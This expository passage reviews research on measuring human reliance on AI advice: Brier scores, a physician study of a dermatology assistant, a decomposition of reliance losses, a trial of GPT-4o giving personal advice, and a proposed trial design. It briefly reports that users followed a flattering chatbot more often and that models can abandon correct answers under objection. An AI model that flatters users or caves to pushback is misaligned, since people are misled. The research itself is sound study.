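The Brier score averages the squared difference between a user's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose three users each get 80 percent of their answers right. The user who always states 80 percent confidence scores 0.16, and the one who always states 99 percent scores 0.20. The third, who states 95 percent for every right answer and 55 percent for every wrong one, scores 0.06. The score therefore improves with both calibration and discrimination.

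Users can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating. If the chance of being right is *p* and the user states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the user states the true chance.

### Forty-six physicians and an AI that cites its sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system called CORA on dermatology questions. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook, then gives an answer along with the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and gave a final answer.

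Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain might have come from thinking again. The published counts suggest that thinking again contributed little. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, the physician never went on to find the right answer.

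The physicians' use of the advice depended heavily on whether they thought the passages supported it.

| Passages judged to support CORA's answer | Errors corrected by right advice | Right answers kept against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

When a passage seemed to support the advice, physicians followed 77 percent of the right advice and 65 percent of the wrong advice. The gap between these rates, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was only 12 points, compared with 26 points without apparent support. Chanda and colleagues think physicians often failed to notice when a passage discussed the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer.

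Physicians had good reason to look for support. CORA was right 93 percent of the time when most raters found a supporting passage, compared with 66 percent when they didn't. But some of its errors also appeared to have support, and physicians rarely resisted those.

Underreliance led to more wrong answers than the false reliance stressed in the paper's title. Physicians ended up with a wrong answer 61 times because they rejected right advice, and 17 times because they gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Even when no passage seemed supportive, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in which one side was right. Physicians couldn't easily have known this, because they received no feedback. Researchers may often overlook such losses, since 13 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance.

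The fall in resistance from 92 to 35 percent is large, but it comes from only 48 decisions. Physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. To find out whether citations cause the problem, researchers would have to randomly attach supporting, irrelevant or no passages to right and wrong answers. They should also ask for final confidence ratings, which the physicians didn't give, because a Brier score can't be calculated without them.

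### Comparing users with the best achievable decision

Rejecting advice that turns out to be right can be sensible if the user had good reason to think the advice had a 40 percent chance of being right and their own answer a 60 percent chance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore compare users with an ideal decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is in each kind of case, much as Zonca and colleagues did with their Bayesian benchmark.

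Their method uses four scores. The baseline is the score from always taking the user's first answer or always taking the AI's, whichever is better. The benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who picks the more promising of the two answers each time. A restricted benchmark is the best score possible for someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as the real user did. The fourth is the user's actual score. The losses are then:

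reliance loss = benchmark − restricted benchmark

discrimination loss = restricted benchmark − user's score

Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline to compare studies with different payoffs.

The counts from the physician study allow a rough version of this calculation.

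| Way of deciding | Right decisions (of 736) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always taking CORA's answer | 644 | 87.5% |
| Perfect choice, siding with CORA as often as the physicians did | 648 | 88.0% |
| Perfect choice between the two answers | 692 | 94.0% |

CORA helped the physicians a lot, but they would have done better by always copying it. They made 84 fewer correct decisions than they would have with perfect choices. Of these, 44 came from siding with CORA too rarely and 40 from siding with it in the wrong cases, including six in which a physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given. The 94 percent figure for perfect choices assumes hindsight that no physician has, so part of the shortfall was unavoidable.

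Separating the two losses can change what a developer should fix. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this caused only a small loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making users generally more sceptical would not have helped much.

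In another reanalysed experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better at it that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from adding their opinions to the AI's. Such an experiment can't show whether a style of advice helps people use their own judgment. To test that, the questions have to include some that users get right and the AI gets wrong.

### When there is no right answer to count

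Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance on AI is harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgments, where it may matter more.

The nearest equivalent to accuracy is the share of people whose choice matches their stated values. In the prostate cancer example, surveillance matches the values of a man who wouldn't accept lasting leakage for a small gain in survival. The result can depend on when the researcher asks about values, because advice can change what people say they value. A man whom an advisor has talked into surgery may afterwards report that survival is all he cares about, and the researcher will count his choice as a success. If the researcher asks only beforehand, a man who changed his mind because he came to understand what leakage involves will count as a failure.

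Researchers can ask people what they value before and after the advice, and randomly vary which option the advice favours. If people's reported values shift towards that option, the advisor is changing those values instead of helping people act on them.

Decisional conflict is a person's uncertainty about which option to take. Researchers measure it with questionnaires about how informed and supported people feel, and how clear they are about what matters to them. An advisor can reduce this conflict by explaining the options well, or by hiding the side effects of one of them. An honest account of a hard choice may increase it. A low score is therefore a good result only if the person also passes a test of the relevant facts.

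Regret comes later and depends partly on luck, since a poor choice often turns out well. A patient who had unnecessary surgery never learns how surveillance would have gone, and may prefer to believe the operation was needed. A question about regret must also specify what the person might regret. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI system on five consecutive days, and measured regret about sharing personal information rather than about acting on the advice.

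Sometimes researchers can identify a poor choice without knowing what the person values. For example, money someone has already spent and can't recover shouldn't affect whether they carry on with a project. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 British and American adults on four biases of this kind. Participants either had no AI, could click for AI advice, saw it automatically, or saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The advice could reduce the biases, but its effect depended on the format and the bias.

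In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) test the recommendation itself in a similar way. They repeat the question, reword it, add plausible details, and move it to a related situation, checking each time whether the model still recommends the same option. A recommendation that changes under rewording has no sound basis, but one that changes only when details are added may be fine as conditional advice. A recommendation can pass every test and still be bad, since a model can be consistently wrong.

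### Well-being two to three weeks later

Later well-being seems the most direct test of personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers randomly assigned a representative British sample of 2,302 people to 20-minute conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95 percent returned two to three weeks later.

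| | Personal advice | Hobby conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the AI's advice | 76% | 60% |
| Well-being just after the conversation | Lower than in the hobby group | – |
| Well-being at follow-up | No detectable difference | – |

At follow-up, the estimated difference on a combined well-being score was −0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. People who said they had followed the advice reported more improvement than those who hadn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Following the AI's suggestions may do some good whatever the topic, or people who are ready to change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

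The stakes hardly affected whether participants followed advice. More than 60 percent followed it even when the problem was severe or the recommended step was consequential. In an exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to follow a chatbot that flattered them.

The trial doesn't show that AI advice is useless, because every group talked to an AI and even the control group received suggestions. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice. Well-being also has so many causes that one good decision may barely affect it, and a wise decision to leave a job could make the next three weeks worse. Neither a null result on well-being nor high compliance shows whether the advice improved decisions.

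The researchers also varied whether GPT-4o gave actionable or general advice, which is the closest the trial came to comparing a committed advisor with a vaguer one. This made no detectable difference to whether people followed the advice or how they felt afterwards. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share of people who followed its advice from 74 to 78 percent. It also slightly improved well-being compared with impersonal advice, but not compared with talking about hobbies.

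Some outcomes take decades, so researchers have to simulate them. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote prompts asking AI models for advice on spending and investing. The researchers simulated people who followed that advice from age 22 to 89 and compared the results with an economic model of good financial decisions. The simulation assumes that people do exactly what the AI recommends.

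### A trial that could separate the styles

Most experiments vary either one feature of advice at a time or several together. A trial could separate the effects of recommending an option, stating a probability and visibly changing the answer. The design below uses 20 questions about tenancy law, each with two options and a settled answer.

Six groups get an AI advisor, in three formats:

- The system recommends one answer and keeps it when the participant objects.
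- The system gives the opposite answer first on half the questions, then switches when the participant objects. On the other half, it keeps its answer.
- The system sets out the case for each answer without recommending either.

Each format comes in two versions, with and without the probability that each answer is right. A seventh group answers without AI. Everyone can search the web. They can also revise their answers, so that improvements from reconsidering aren't counted as a benefit of AI.

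In the four recommendation groups, every participant sends the same objection, "I don't think that's right". If the system gives a probability, it does so only with its final answer. All four groups receive the same final recommendations, so any difference between them must come from the visible switch. The trial doesn't need to measure how often objections make models abandon correct answers, because developers can test that without human participants, as Laban and colleagues did.

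The final recommendation is right on 15 questions and wrong on five. Its errors should be ones a real model made, since invented errors may be easier to spot. The system gives a probability of 90 percent on ten questions and gets nine of them right, and it gives 60 percent on the other ten and gets six right. Its confidence is therefore calibrated, so users have good reason to treat the two sets differently.

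A study could ask participants to answer a random half of the questions before they see the AI's advice. Researchers need these first answers to calculate how many errors participants corrected and how many right answers they kept, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected them. But most people consult an AI before forming an opinion, so the other half of the questions would show whether the same advice format works best when participants see the advice first.

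Akbulut and colleagues calculated that they needed 380 people per group to have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. At that size, the trial's seven groups would total 2,660 people. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the trial could detect a difference in accuracy of about 4 points. If participants answer 60 percent of the questions correctly without advice, each recommendation group would provide about 570 cases in which a participant receives wrong advice after a correct first answer, compared with 48 in the physician study.

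The participants should include both tenants and professional housing advisers. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices. A short test should measure what each participant knows, because self-ratings are unreliable. The study would need a larger sample to show reliably whether different formats suit experts and novices.

The trial should also record how long people take and how many sources they open. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) argue in *The Value of AI Advice* that the value of advice is the improvement in decisions minus the burden of dealing with it, and that contradictory advice takes experts the most time. Suppose users get 70 of 100 questions right with a recommendation, at one minute each, and 72 right with both options set out, at three minutes each. The two additional right answers take 200 more minutes. That could be worthwhile if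 the questions are about disputes over £1,000 deposits, but not if they are about which film to watch.

Three weeks later, participants answer new questions without AI, which shows whether any format taught them something or made them worse at judging alone. The researchers should also recruit tenants with real disputes and ask them after three months what they did, how the dispute ended and whether they regret following or rejecting the advice.

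A separate task covers decisions that depend on the participant's values. A landlord offers £600 to settle a dispute over £1,000, and the tenant has a 70 percent chance of winning the full amount by refusing. Refusing brings in £700 on average, so a tenant should settle only if certainty and a quick end are worth more than £100 to them. Participants first state how much these are worth to them. The system then recommends the same option to everyone, recommends whichever option fits the participant's figure, or sets out both options evenly. Afterwards, participants state their figure again.

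| Style | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Commit | Users get more answers right with a recommendation than with both options set out, when both versions show the same probabilities |
| Hedge with a probability | Users follow the 90 percent answers more and the 60 percent answers less than without numbers, and their Brier scores fall |
| Reverse visibly | After a switch, users reject more wrong recommendations and no more right ones |
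| Abstain | On the 60 percent questions, users without AI do better than users with it |
| Present balance | Users get more factual answers right, or more of their settlement choices match the figure they gave beforehand |

If stating a probability changes how often users follow the 90 percent and 60 percent answers by the same amount, it has changed the system's influence without helping users tell which answers are more reliable. If users reject more correct recommendations after the system changes its answer, the system should do its checking before it first answers. If participants in the settlement task do better with recommendations matched to their figure than in either of the other versions, an advisor should ask about users' values and then commit to a recommendation.

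The best format for factual questions may depend on how accurate the AI is, as in the comparison of debate with a single advocate. Researchers should therefore publish, for every format, how often users end up right when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Developers can then apply those rates to the measured accuracy of their own systems.
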